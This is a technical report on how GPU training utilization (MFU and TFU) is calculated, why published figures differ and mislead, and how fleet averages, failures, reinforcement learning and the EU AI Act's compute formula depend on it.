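When training uses 8- or 4-bit numbers, developers can calculate utilization by dividing achieved throughput by the peak for that format or by the BF16 peak. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* uses the peak of the format in which the model trains. *CCL-Bench 1.0* always uses the BF16 peak. DeepSeek also used the BF16 peak for DeepSeek-V3, although it trained that model mostly in FP8.

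Nvidia's internal model shows the size of the difference. Fan and colleagues trained it in MXFP8, an 8-bit format, and measured 1,060 TFLOP/s per GPU. The GB300's BF16 peak is 2,500 TFLOP/s, which *Mixture-of-Kittens* (2026) confirms is half the chip's MXFP8 peak. The two possible percentages are therefore

MFU against the BF16 peak = 1,060 ÷ 2,500 = 42%

MFU against the FP8 peak = 1,060 ÷ 5,000 = 21%

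The second figure matches Beam's steady-state MFU, but each of Beam's GPUs did only about 470 TFLOP/s of useful work, less than half as much. Meta's Llama 4 announcement has the same ambiguity. It reports 390 TFLOP/s per GPU for Behemoth in FP8, which is 39% of the BF16 peak or 20% of the FP8 peak if the GPUs were H100s.

The gap widens with 4-bit arithmetic. Hu calls his measure "BF16 MFU" and notes that it can exceed 100%, because 4-bit hardware can surpass the BF16 peak. He trained the same 8-billion-parameter model in several formats on GB200s, whose 4-bit peak is 10,000 TFLOP/s, four times their BF16 peak. MXFP4 in the table is another 4-bit format.

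| Format and software | Useful TFLOP/s per GPU | Share of BF16 peak | Share of 4-bit peak | Share of mixed peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,090 | 43.6% | – | 43.6% |
| NVFP4, Nvidia's software | 1,600 | 64.0% | 16.0% | 29% |
| MXFP4, custom kernels | 2,157 | 86.3% | 21.6% | 39% |

The 4-bit peak is too strict a standard for these runs because only the linear layers inside the model used 4-bit multiplication. Hu kept the output layer in BF16. By his FLOP formula, the 4-bit layers account for 72% of the work, and attention and the output layer for the other 28%. The last column divides the work in each part by the peak for its precision. At those peaks, a token would take 4.2 microseconds of 4-bit arithmetic and 6.4 microseconds of BF16 arithmetic, so a GPU would process about 94,000 tokens per second. The MXFP4 run processed 37,247, or 39% of that.

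By this measure, the custom 4-bit run used the hardware almost as well as the BF16 run did, while the run with Nvidia's standard software used it much less well. Measuring against the BF16 peak obscures that difference because both 4-bit runs score above the BF16 run. By the same calculation, the 4-bit hardware could not have made this model four times as fast. Even at full speed throughout, the run's "BF16 MFU" would have been 218% rather than 400%.

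Large production runs mix formats too. NVIDIA pretrained the 550-billion-parameter *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) in NVFP4 but kept the last 15% of the network, the attention projections and several other parts in higher precision. The GB300's 4-bit peak is three times its FP8 peak, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), compared with twice on the GB200. Hu's MXFP4 speed of 2,157 TFLOP/s would therefore be 14% of the GB300's 4-bit peak.

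Useful TFLOP/s per GPU is the safest figure for comparing how fast different chips train, and the BF16 peak is a workable common reference point. The mixed peak suits engineers who want to know how much of the hardware's capacity is unused.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

Utilization figures that use the same peak can still differ because they count FLOPs differently. Whether the count includes attention matters most for long sequences. NVIDIA trained Qwen3-235B on GB300s with sequences of 4,096 and 131,072 tokens. NVIDIA's FLOP count includes attention, while Reflection's rule includes only the model's 22 billion active parameters. The table shows utilization under both counts, calculated from the same measured speeds and the BF16 peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s.

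| Sequence length | Tokens per second per GPU | MFU with attention | MFU without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 6,583 | 39% | 35% |
| 131,072 | 1,556 | 46% | 8% |

Longer sequences raised MFU when attention computation was counted, but cut it by more than three-quarters when attention was left out. Some of the drop from 21% to 7.7% between Beam's pretraining and its longest midtraining stage may therefore come from attention computation that Reflection didn't count, rather than from lower efficiency.

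Developers who do count attention also disagree about how much of it to include. DeepSeek's 2025 paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives the model's training MFU as about 44% if the calculation includes every pair of tokens, and 39% if it includes only the pairs that the model uses.

Reports can assume different peak throughputs for the same number format. Reflection uses 2,250 TFLOP/s for Beam, which is 10% below the usual BF16 peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s for GPUs in GB300 racks. With the usual peak, Beam's steady-state MFU would be 19% instead of 21%.

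Reported utilization also depends on the time period measured. Beam's average includes slow steps after restarts, whereas Hu took the median of steps 40 to 100 and Fan and colleagues took medians over a throughput test. *CCL-Bench 1.0* uses different periods for different chips. For TPUs, it divides the FLOPs by the time in which the operations performing them were active, so gaps between operations don't lower the result.

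Some useful work takes time without counting as model FLOPs. Fan and colleagues used Muon, an optimizer that performs extra matrix multiplications to prepare each update, but their FLOP count covers only the forward and backward passes. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a new way of connecting layers lengthened the overlapped part of each pipeline step by 6.7%. To stop sudden jumps in the training loss, DeepSeek also used a temporary routing method that added about 20% to the running time while active. Changes like these can be worthwhile even though they lower MFU, if they help a model learn or keep a run from failing.

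Conversely, a higher MFU can come with worse learning. Hu's fastest recipe reached 87.7% MFU but finished with a training loss 6.5% above the BF16 run's. The recipe that reached 86.3% finished 2.1% above the BF16 run, and Nvidia's software with the last four blocks in BF16 finished 0.9% above it at 62.7% MFU. Each result comes from a single run, and the ranking changed on other tests. On separate validation data, the 86.3% recipe did slightly better than BF16.

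Reported MFU can also be wrong because of a mistake. Pedersen and colleagues found one run whose MFU fell from 54% to 18% once its FLOP count was corrected.

### What changed together

The table's dense models suggest that utilization fell from the A100 to the H100, as it did in the controlled experiments. The best A100-generation results are around 55%, while Llama 3 reached 38–43% on H100s. Some H100 runs did better, with the middle-sized Neurograf models reaching 48–52% on four GPUs. The family's smallest and largest models did much worse, and the smallest was limited mainly by overhead rather than arithmetic. Hu's BF16 run on 32 of the newer GB200s reached 43.6%, close to Llama 3's best figure, but its model was 50 times smaller.

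Comparing entries by cluster size is even less informative. MegaScale used 12,288 GPUs and has one of the highest percentages. Better evidence comes from developers who changed the number of chips for one model. Llama 3's MFU fell by two percentage points when Meta doubled the cluster and kept the batch the same, which halved the number of sequences for each copy of the model. Fan and colleagues went from 4,096 to 12,288 GPUs with one sequence per GPU, and throughput per GPU fell by 2%. When they doubled the cluster from 6,144 to 12,288 GPUs with a fixed batch, throughput per GPU fell by 8%. These results agree with the controlled experiments, in which adding chips reduced utilization only slightly as long as each chip still had enough work.

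Software still affects utilization at this scale. Fan and colleagues split each layer's parameters among GPUs, as FSDP does, but let each matrix multiplication start once its own parameters arrive, without waiting for those of the whole block. On a shortened version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 256 GPUs, 20% of the time spent collecting parameters in the backward pass did not overlap with computation, compared with 80% for Nvidia's FSDP software. Training was 1.25 times as fast on 256 GPUs and 1.55 times as fast on 1,024. One developer could therefore report an MFU about 1.5 times that of another with the same chips, model and cluster.

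Huawei's two models offer the table's closest comparison of dense and sparse training. The mixture-of-experts model had an MFU of 30%, compared with over 50% for the dense model, although it used fewer chips. The gap is consistent with sparsity lowering MFU, but the models also differed in size and software. The sparse model needs far fewer FLOPs per token than a dense model with the same total number of parameters, so its lower MFU doesn't make it a worse choice.

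Only Hu's runs compare number formats on one model and one type of chip, and even he adjusted the batch size per GPU and the recomputation settings for each format. The other runs in the table differ in several ways at once. For example, MFU was 41% for Llama 3 and 21% for Beam, both calculated against a BF16 peak. Llama 3 is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 16,384 H100 GPUs, while Beam is a sparse model with 23 billion active parameters, trained on 6,144 GB300 GPUs. The two reports don't provide enough information to determine how much each of these differences contributed to the 20-point gap.

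## Utilization measured across whole fleets

Published MFU figures mostly describe large, carefully tuned runs. A company's chips also run small experiments, failed attempts and reinforcement learning, and some sit idle. In Nvidia's own data, average utilization across this mix is 17–20% of peak, about half of what well-tuned runs reach.

### Reading utilization from the chip

To calculate MFU for a whole fleet, an operator would need the correct FLOPs per token for every model on it. When Pedersen and colleagues reviewed a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters, only about 20% of workloads reported MFU. Profiling tools can count the operations that each kernel executes, but NVIDIA notes that profiling slows the job too much for routine monitoring.

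Pedersen and colleagues instead combine two readings from running Nvidia GPUs, the clock speed and the share of clock cycles in which the Tensor Cores are active.

TFU = share of cycles with Tensor Cores active × actual clock ÷ maximum clock

The second factor is necessary because peak throughput is calculated at the maximum clock. The metric is called Overall FLOP Utilization (OFU) in the May 2026 paper and Tensor Flop Utilization (TFU) in Nvidia's blog post of December 2026. If an H100's Tensor Cores are active in 30% of cycles and the clock averages 1,600 MHz, against a maximum of 1,830 MHz, TFU is 30% × 1,600 ÷ 1,830, or 26%.

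TFU counts everything the Tensor Cores execute, including recomputation and padding, which MFU leaves out. This makes TFU closer to HFU, although Nvidia presents it as a stand-in for MFU. In the single-chip tests, padding typically raised TFU by one or two percentage points. Like MFU, TFU ignores the chip's ordinary arithmetic units.

The counters also record a busy cycle the same way in every number format, so an operator doesn't need to know which formats a job uses. But a TFU of 30% in NVFP4 represents about four times as many FLOPs per second as 30% in BF16.

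The chip averages Tensor Core activity over each interval but reports its clock speed only at the instant of the reading. The resulting uncertainty is small, below 0.22 percentage points in a 50-minute test with readings every 30 seconds.

### The 608 production jobs

Pedersen and colleagues tested TFU on 608 H100 jobs, which came from 26 users and used 8 to 5,888 GPUs. Mean TFU was 25.0%, compared with a mean reported MFU of 25.1%.

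The two metrics' averages agree more closely than their values for individual jobs, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For a single job, the metrics differed by 6.2 percentage points on average. Their correlation across jobs was 0.53, which rose to 0.78 after the researchers excluded 82 jobs whose FLOPs the training software had miscounted.

The table combines some of the smaller job sizes.

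| GPUs per job | Jobs | Mean MFU | Mean difference from TFU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–64 | 106 | 24.0% | 7.0 |
| 128–256 | 124 | 21.7% | 7.3 |
| 288 | 65 | 40.1% | 18.0 |
| 512–736 | 155 | 23.9% | 3.6 |
| 768 | 57 | 16.9% | 1.2 |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% | 4.1 |
| 1,536 | 10 | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0% | 2.6 |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% | 1.5 |

The two metrics agree best on large jobs, which use most of the GPU time. MFU doesn't consistently rise or fall with job size. The 5,888-GPU jobs averaged 13.6%, but the 2,944-GPU jobs had about the same MFU as those on 64 GPUs or fewer. These jobs trained different models, so the table can't show how adding GPUs affects MFU for a given model.

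An average over jobs gives an 8-GPU experiment the same weight as a job on 5,888 GPUs. Weighting each job by its number of GPUs lowers mean MFU from 25% to about 23%. Weighting by GPU-hours would also require each job's duration.

### Errors in counting FLOPs

Most of the 288-GPU group's high MFU was an error. One of its jobs, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, had a reported MFU of 54.27%, while the hardware counters showed 25.58%. The reported figure made it look like one of the most efficient jobs on the fleet.

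The model shrinks each token's vector from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts. The FLOPs in an expert grow in proportion to the width of the vectors it receives, so these experts do a quarter of the work that they would do at full width. Nvidia's Megatron-LM library assumed the full width and counted four times too many FLOPs for them. The experts account for roughly two-thirds of the model's true total, so the total came out about 2.9 times too high. With the correct count, MFU is

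54.27% ÷ 2.94 = 18.45%

The job trained at the same speed as before, and only its percentage changed. TFU is still seven points above the corrected MFU. Pedersen and colleagues don't explain the remaining gap, but padding and any recomputation would raise TFU relative to MFU.

A second error affected models that combine attention with other kinds of layers, such as Mamba, an alternative to attention that needs less compute on long sequences. Megatron-LM counted every layer as attention followed by a dense network. One such job reported an MFU of 24.51%, but its TFU was 15.56%. After Nvidia's engineers corrected the formula, runs of a similar model reported about 18% on both metrics.

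In a third case, the software's count was arguably right. It reported 26% MFU for an 8-billion-parameter model that generates images and videos, running on 256 GB200s, while TFU was 34%. Pedersen and colleagues traced the gap to activation recomputation, which the formula had left out. Including it raised the figure to 33%. But MFU is supposed to exclude recomputation, so 26% was the correct MFU and 33% was the HFU. An operator who treated TFU as MFU would overstate this job's useful work by about 30%.

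A threefold counting error is larger than the drop in utilization from the A100 to the H100 in any of the controlled experiments. Such an error is most likely in models with unusual designs, because someone has to update the formula for each new kind of layer. A surprisingly high MFU for a new architecture may therefore result more from an error in its FLOP count than from fast training.

The counters have also exposed real slowdowns. A robotics group at Nvidia traced low TFU on a job with 256 H100s to a debugging option left on in the shared code. The option ran extra checks through the CPUs before every exchange between GPUs, leaving the Tensor Cores idle in the meantime. Removing it raised TFU by a factor of 2.5. The ordinary "GPU utilization" metric in monitoring tools could easily have missed the slowdown.

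### An effective peak for mixed formats

Pedersen and colleagues also monitored a much larger run, in which an Nvidia lab pretrained a mixture-of-experts model on 6,144 GB200s. They analyzed 711 hours of training from 174 jobs. TFU and MFU had a correlation of 0.98 across jobs and differed by less than one percentage point on average.

The run normally mixed NVFP4, FP8 and BF16, so no single format's peak could serve as the denominator. The researchers used an effective peak:

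Effective peak = total FLOPs ÷ sum over formats of (FLOPs in the format ÷ peak for the format)

The sum in the denominator is the time the work would take if every operation ran at the peak for its own format. Suppose a GB200 performs half its FLOPs in NVFP4, a quarter in FP8 and a quarter in BF16. For every 100 trillion FLOPs, the three parts would take 50 ÷ 10,000, 25 ÷ 5,000 and 25 ÷ 2,500 seconds, or 0.02 seconds in total. The effective peak is 100 ÷ 0.02 = 5,000 TFLOP/s. Averaging the three peaks by their share of FLOPs would give 6,875 TFLOP/s, which is too high because the slower formats account for a larger share of the time than of the FLOPs. The mixed peak for Hu's 4-bit training uses the same method.

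Several times during the run, engineers switched to BF16 alone to track down problems. Throughput per GPU stayed roughly constant, but MFU rose because the effective peak is lower in BF16. In the example, the peak falls from 5,000 to 2,500 TFLOP/s, so a GPU that delivers 1,000 TFLOP/s has an MFU of 20% in mixed precision and 40% in BF16. (These percentages are invented, since Pedersen and colleagues published this run's utilization only relative to its average.) TFU also rose, because the Tensor Cores need more cycles to do the same work in BF16 and so were active for more of the time.

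Higher utilization therefore didn't mean faster training here. The peak figures for narrow formats also didn't predict training speed. Over these periods, a chip with a 4-bit peak four times its BF16 peak trained at about the same speed with 4-bit arithmetic as without it, so something other than Tensor Core speed must have limited the run.

### Fleet averages

In Pedersen and colleagues' review of Nvidia's internal clusters, training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, compared with the 35–50% they consider healthy. The average excludes the 80% of GPU-hours for which no MFU was reported. The true average may well have been lower, because teams that report MFU probably pay more attention to efficiency, and the errors in Megatron-LM inflated some of the reports.

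NVIDIA's blog post gives a broader figure based on the hardware counters. According to its summary, which the page labels as AI-generated, TFU averaged 17.2% for general language-model training over 54.8 million GPU-hours, equivalent to about 6,300 GPUs running for a year. The best-tuned runs reached 30–40%. Since TFU includes padding and recomputation, average MFU would have been somewhat lower.

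Both averages come from Nvidia, which makes the chips and much of the software. Other developers have less access to expertise on Nvidia hardware, but Nvidia's research fleet may also run an unusual number of short, untuned experiments. It is hard to know whether a company that spends most of its computing on a few large models would do better. These are the best fleet-wide measurements available for now. They suggest that anyone who estimates a fleet's training computation by applying the 40% utilization of a well-tuned run to all its chips could be too high by a factor of two or more.

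### xAI's 11%

The most widely repeated fleet figure is for xAI, the AI company that SpaceX acquired in February 2026. The Information reported that xAI had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs but had recently achieved an MFU of only about 11%. Its source had seen an internal memo with the data. A researcher at a rival company called that figure "appallingly low", but said that most of xAI's competitors find it hard to exceed 40%.

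Every one of xAI's GPUs could have been working at an MFU of 11%, but some press accounts misread the percentage as the share of GPUs in use. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* puts the number in use at about 60,000. At an MFU of 11%, 500,000 GPUs do as much useful arithmetic as 137,500 at 40%. The article also compares xAI with 43–46% for the fleets of Meta and Google, but those numbers match the MFU of individual training runs, Llama 3 on 8,192 GPUs and PaLM.

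It is less clear whether xAI's own figure describes training runs or the whole fleet. MFU normally refers to a run, and other reports point to problems with training itself. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* quotes a memo in which xAI's president, Michael Nicolls, calls the training performance of the company's compute "embarrassingly low". *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had latency problems when it tried to connect its Colossus 1 data center to two other campuses more than 10 miles away. The site's aging network and mix of chip generations made these problems worse. Slow links make chips wait during a run, which lowers its MFU.

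The Information attributes the low figure partly to "bursty" use, in which researchers run an experiment and then pause to study the results. Idle time between jobs can lower a fleet's average but doesn't affect the MFU of a run. If xAI's training runs reached 35% MFU and took up 31% of its GPU time, and the rest of that time contributed nothing, the fleet would average 11%.

As a fleet average, xAI's 11% is well below Nvidia's 17–20%, but the gap is much smaller than with a rival's best run at 40%. As an average for training runs, it is close to the 12–14% of Nvidia's own jobs on 1,536 and 5,888 GPUs. The reports also don't specify a number format, and dividing by the FP8 peak instead of the BF16 peak would halve the percentage. The figure is good evidence that xAI used its chips poorly in early 2026, but it can't show that very large clusters are inherently inefficient.

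### From installed chips to useful work

A company loses some of its chips' training capacity in several ways. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (October 2026), by the AI Infrastructure team at the nonprofit research institute Ai2, describes some of them. Availability is how often the hardware is healthy and ready for work. Occupancy is the fraction of available time assigned to a workload. Goodput, in the sense used for training runs, is the share of a job's reserved time that produces lasting progress. MFU is the share of peak throughput that the chips deliver during that time.

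Multiplying the four gives the fleet's useful arithmetic as a share of its peak. With illustrative values of 95% for availability, 90% for occupancy, 90% for goodput and 40% for MFU,

95% × 90% × 90% × 40% = 31%

In a fleet of 10,000 GPUs, 9,500 would be healthy at any moment, 8,550 would have a job and 7,695 would be making lasting progress. At 40% MFU, those 7,695 would do as much useful arithmetic as 3,078 GPUs at peak. Each of the first three losses is 10% or less, but together they put the fleet almost a quarter below the 4,000 GPUs' worth of arithmetic it would do if every GPU were making lasting progress at 40% MFU.

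The layers must not overlap. For example, Beam's average MFU already includes the slow steps after restarts, so subtracting those steps from goodput as well would count the same loss twice.

Google's engineers measure their TPU fleet with a similar product of three factors, described in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025). Scheduling goodput is how often an application has all the chips it needs, runtime goodput is how often it makes progress once it has them, and program goodput is how close it then comes to the ideal speed in a roofline model. Engineers can use the separate factors to decide whether to work on the scheduler, on failures and startup, or on the program itself.

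### Failures and restarts

A large training run usually stops when a single component fails, because every chip depends on the others' results. Developers therefore save checkpoints, copies of the model's state, and resume from the latest one. Each failure costs the time to restart plus the work done since that checkpoint, which on average is half the interval between checkpoints:

Share of time lost ≈ (restart time + half the checkpoint interval) ÷ time between failures

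Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,384 GPUs had 419 component failures in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours, according to Uptime Institute. If a restart takes 10 minutes and the run saves a checkpoint every 10 minutes, each failure loses an average of 15 minutes, or 8% of the time. A cluster four times as large with equally reliable parts would fail about every 46 minutes and lose 32% of its time. Goodput can therefore fall as clusters grow even when MFU holds steady, unless restarts get faster or parts more reliable.

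Failure rates vary widely between clusters. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), Meta researchers modeled the time between failures using data from two shared clusters. CoreWeave's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Benchmark Results* cites the study's figure of 0.33 days, or about eight hours, between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. That is one failure per 340 GPU-days, compared with one per 2,100 in the Llama 3 run. At the research clusters' rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail every half hour. The two sources may not count the same events as failures, so the sixfold difference is approximate.

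The Meta researchers also estimated how a job's parameters affect the share of its time spent on productive training. They found that large jobs are the most vulnerable to failures, although most jobs on both clusters are small. A fleet can therefore have few failed jobs and still lose much of its GPU time to failures.

Nvidia estimates that failures and restarts account for 10% of power use in data centers as a whole, according to *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, 2026). This is similar to the 8% in the example, but power only approximates lost time because a GPU uses less power while it is waiting.

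### Why chips sit idle when demand is high

Chips can sit idle even when researchers are waiting for them. At Ai2, about 150 researchers share thousands of H100s, B200s and B300s, and at any moment they request two to three times as many GPUs as are available. Ai2 first gave some important projects exclusive use of certain GPUs. Those GPUs sat idle whenever a project had nothing ready to run, while other teams waited.

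Large jobs make scheduling harder. Wongpanich and colleagues explain that a training job can't start until all the TPUs it requested are free, and they may have to be near one another. Chips can sit unused when the free ones are too few or too scattered. Google also keeps some machines underused on purpose so that urgent jobs can start quickly.

High occupancy does not prove that GPUs are doing useful work either. Ai2 found that some researchers kept GPUs occupied with jobs that did nothing, so that they would have a machine ready when they needed to debug. These GPUs counted as occupied but had a TFU of zero. Ai2 has since replaced its priority system with budgets of GPU time, which managers divide among projects in advance, so teams keep their share without holding on to particular chips.

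TFU would expose these empty jobs, but people can also inflate TFU. Some xAI teams reran completed tests to report better usage, according to *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (ypyl, 2026), a digest of The Information's reporting. Repeated tests keep the Tensor Cores busy but add nothing to a model. The incentive to inflate usage may have grown since then, because Elon Musk warned SpaceX engineers that "wasting GPUs" is a firing offense, as *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports. Ai2 tries to account for this problem with another metric that hardware counters can't measure, called impact, which is how often the most valuable workloads receive the GPUs.

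### Why reinforcement learning lowers the product

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer's software scores these attempts, called rollouts, and updates the model to favor the successful ones. Generating rollouts often takes most of the GPU time, as it did for Beam.

A model generates text one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. At every step, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory but use them for only one token per attempt, so arithmetic intensity is roughly the number of attempts in progress at once. With 64 attempts, an H100 can reach at most about 22% of its peak under the roofline model. Attention lowers this limit further because the chip also has to read stored data about each attempt's earlier tokens. In pretraining, by contrast, all the tokens of a sequence are known in advance, so the chips can process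 thousands at once.

Rollouts also differ in length. As the short ones finish, each read of the weights serves fewer rollouts, and the GPUs that update the model may have to wait for the longest rollout to finish. When a task involves running code or a simulation, the Tensor Cores can be idle until the result arrives. NVIDIA's summary accordingly lists lower TFU as normal for jobs with many rollouts. Measured MFU in EngGPT2's post-training was well below 10%.

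Suppose the GPUs that generate rollouts average 5% of peak and those that update the model average 30%. With four-fifths of the GPUs on rollouts, reinforcement learning averages 10%. If it takes twice as much GPU time as pretraining, roughly as it did for Beam, and pretraining still reaches 40%, the combined average is 20%. The example fleet's useful arithmetic then drops from 31% of peak to

95% × 90% × 90% × 20% = 15%

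Every pretraining run in this fleet would still have a utilization of 40%. A developer that moves GPU time from pretraining to reinforcement learning can therefore halve its fleet-wide utilization without any of its software or hardware getting worse. The model may learn more from a FLOP of reinforcement learning than from another FLOP of pretraining, so the lower percentage doesn't mean the GPU time was wasted.

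## Datasets of many runs and the trend over time

Among the largest training runs with known figures, utilization seems to have risen by about 10% a year since 2018, even though it was lower on the H100 than on the A100 in controlled tests. Better software is probably the main reason the two results differ. But the trend is based on only 22 models, and a few recent runs are enough to flatten it.

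### Epoch AI's estimate

The computation in a training run is the product of four numbers: peak throughput per chip, number of chips, training time and utilization. To find out what drove the growth in training compute, Epoch AI estimated how fast each had grown. Its sample consists of models released from 2018 onward that were among the ten with the most training compute at release. For each quantity, Epoch fitted a line to the logarithm of the values over time, then repeated the fit on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the result varied.

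| Quantity | Growth factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 |
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 |
| Training time | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 |
| Utilization (22 models) | 1.1 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Training compute | 4.17 | 3.74–4.62 |

The range for utilization is a 90% interval, and the others run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the resampled results.

Epoch calculated each factor's share of the growth by dividing the logarithm of its growth rate by the sum of the logarithms for all factors. Utilization's share is 7%, with an interval of 0–12%. Epoch left utilization out of the main result because both the sample and the trend were small.

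A yearly factor of 1.1 compounds to 1.8 over six years, and the ends of the interval compound to no change and a tripling. Peak throughput per chip grew almost eightfold over six years at Epoch's rate.

The other rows of the table allow a rough check, because if utilization rose, training compute should have grown faster than the product of the other three factors. That product grew by a factor of 3.65 a year, compared with 4.17 for training compute, a gap that a 14% yearly rise in utilization could explain. But Epoch attributes the gap to missing data, since different models lack different figures. For models with all three figures, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year, slightly faster than compute, so these estimates show no rise in utilization. The 90% interval for the difference between the two growth rates is −0.4 to 0.7, which is consistent with either a 10% yearly rise in utilization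 or a decline of several percent.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020. It attributes this growth to more chips, longer training and better processors, and lists no trend for utilization.

### Filling in missing values

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) selected 276 of the 796 notable models in Epoch's database. The selected models were released between October 2015 and December 2023 and had training compute estimates. The main results cover 45 of these, again the ones in the top ten at release. They took utilization from each model's original publication where possible.

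They needed it because developers often don't disclose how long they used their chips. In that case, the researchers could work backward from the training compute:

Chip-hours = training FLOPs ÷ (utilization × peak FLOP/s per chip × 3,600)

If the true utilization is half the assumed value, the run took twice as many chip-hours, and its estimated cost should double. Cottier and colleagues considered their chip-hour estimates accurate only to within a factor of three.

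Their paper names no default for models with unreported utilization. The database's documentation, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, bases the assumed value on comparable models from a similar period and describes 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs. For OpenAI's ImageGPT, which took about 2,500 V100-days, Epoch assumed 30% utilization and the V100's 16-bit peak of 125 TFLOP/s, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Epoch prefers to count operations from the model's design and data where possible, since this requires no assumption about utilization.

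Values filled in this way aren't independent evidence of a trend, because they are copied from the published ones. If developers with good results are more likely to publish them, the filled-in values will also be too high.

### Why the trend differs from the controlled tests

Utilization rose from the V100 to the A100 in the one controlled comparison of those chips, which is consistent with the upward trend in the early part of Epoch's sample, when developers were making that switch. But moving from the A100 to the H100 cut utilization by roughly 30–45% in controlled tests, so it is unclear how the trend could have kept rising once developers switched to H100s.

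Software could explain it. By Cottier and colleagues' dates, the H100 came out 2.4 years after the A100, and a 10% yearly trend would raise utilization by a factor of 1.25 over that time. Other changes would have had to raise utilization by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2 to produce that increase and also offset the drop between the chips. Better software has produced gains of that size. It raised MFU by a factor of 1.8 for a model of Megatron-Turing NLG's size on A100s, and it roughly doubled the share of peak that attention could reach on H100s.

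The run reports fit this account. Llama 3's MFU on H100s was higher than the early results on A100-generation chips but lower than the best one. Utilization can trend upward across all these runs even if each new chip starts below the level its predecessor eventually reached.

Growth in model size explains much less. When Narayanan and colleagues increased the size of the model in their test, MFU rose only from about 33% to 39%, a gain that would take less than two years on Epoch's trend. The largest dense models in the run reports also stopped growing after PaLM in 2022.

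Publication bias surely raises the average, because a developer with a poor figure has little reason to publish it. Cottier and colleagues warn that relying on public information may bias their dataset. The average job on Nvidia's H100s had an MFU of 25%, below the 30–50% that Epoch considers typical. However, this bias could create a false rise in MFU only if developers had become more selective over time. This is plausible, since MFU became a standard measure of engineering skill only after 2022, but it can't be tested with these datasets. A better test would be to calculate MFU for every model with known chip-hours, active parameters and training tokens, whether or not its developer reported a percentage.

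The switch from HFU to MFU in 2022 could bias the trend the other way, because early entries that are really HFU would make a true rise look smaller. Cottier and colleagues list BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, at 150 TFLOP/s per A100 and 48% MFU. If the 150 includes full recomputation, as the 140 for GPT-3 in Narayanan and colleagues' paper does, BLOOM's MFU was 36%.

Recent runs matter most, but Cottier and colleagues' data end in 2023, before most of the large mixture-of-experts runs with published utilization. The table gives the result of fitting the same kind of line to the large models with an MFU stated in the run reports. The runs through 2024 are GPT-3, Gopher, Megatron-Turing NLG, PaLM, MegaScale, Llama 3 (at 41%) and DeepSeek-V3 (at 39%). The runs from 2025 and 2026 are Pangu Ultra, Pangu Ultra MoE and Beam.

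| Runs included | Number of runs | Change in MFU per year | Change without GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2024 | 7 | +16% | +11% |
| 2020–2026 | 10 | +3% | −2% |
| Dense models only, 2020–2025 | 7 | +16% | +12% |

Adding three runs reduces the yearly rise from 16% to 3%, and dropping GPT-3 as well turns it into a slight decline. The dense models alone still show a clear rise, so the flattening comes from mixture-of-experts models, which tend to have lower MFU. The sample is small and was chosen for convenience, and Huawei's two percentages may be relative to a different kind of peak from the others. Still, it shows that a trend from 22 models could change sign with the choice of runs, and that extending Epoch's 10% a year to today's sparse models would be a mistake.

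### Estimating training compute from outside

Outsiders also use utilization in the other direction, to estimate how much computation went into a model when they know only the hardware and the training time:

Training FLOPs = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds. At the BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s per chip, the chips could perform 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. The estimated training compute is 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOPs at 40% utilization and 1.5 × 10²⁵ at 20%. Both assumptions are reasonable for a run of this size, so an outsider who knows the chips and dates exactly can still be off by a factor of two.

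If the 40% doesn't account for time lost to crashes and restarts, the outsider also has to multiply by goodput. At 80% goodput, the estimate drops to 2.5 × 10²⁵.

An outsider who assumed that Beam's pretraining ran at 40% of the BF16 peak, the middle of Epoch's typical range, would estimate 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, slightly more than three times the actual 3.3 × 10²⁴. Epoch gives its highest confidence rating, which means accurate to within a factor of three either way, to estimates in which only utilization is uncertain. The Beam estimate would fall just outside that margin.

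### The European Commission's method

These errors can have legal consequences, because the EU's AI Act uses training compute to help decide which models carry systemic risk. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOPs. Assuming 40% would put Beam's pretraining above the threshold on its own, although the true figure is about a third of it. (The Act also counts later training stages, so Beam's full total is higher.)

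The European Commission (2025) includes a hardware-based formula in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak throughput per chip and U the average utilization over that duration. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. Providers may instead count operations from the model's design. For some large dense models, for example, they can multiply six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens.

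The Commission assumes 50% utilization in both of its hardware-based examples. The formula gives about 10²³ FLOPs for an image model that took 200,000 A100-hours, and about 6.5 × 10²³ for a language model that took 370,000 H100-hours. The 50% is an illustration, not a recommended default, but it is high for an H100. At the 25% average utilization of Nvidia's jobs, the second estimate would be half as large.

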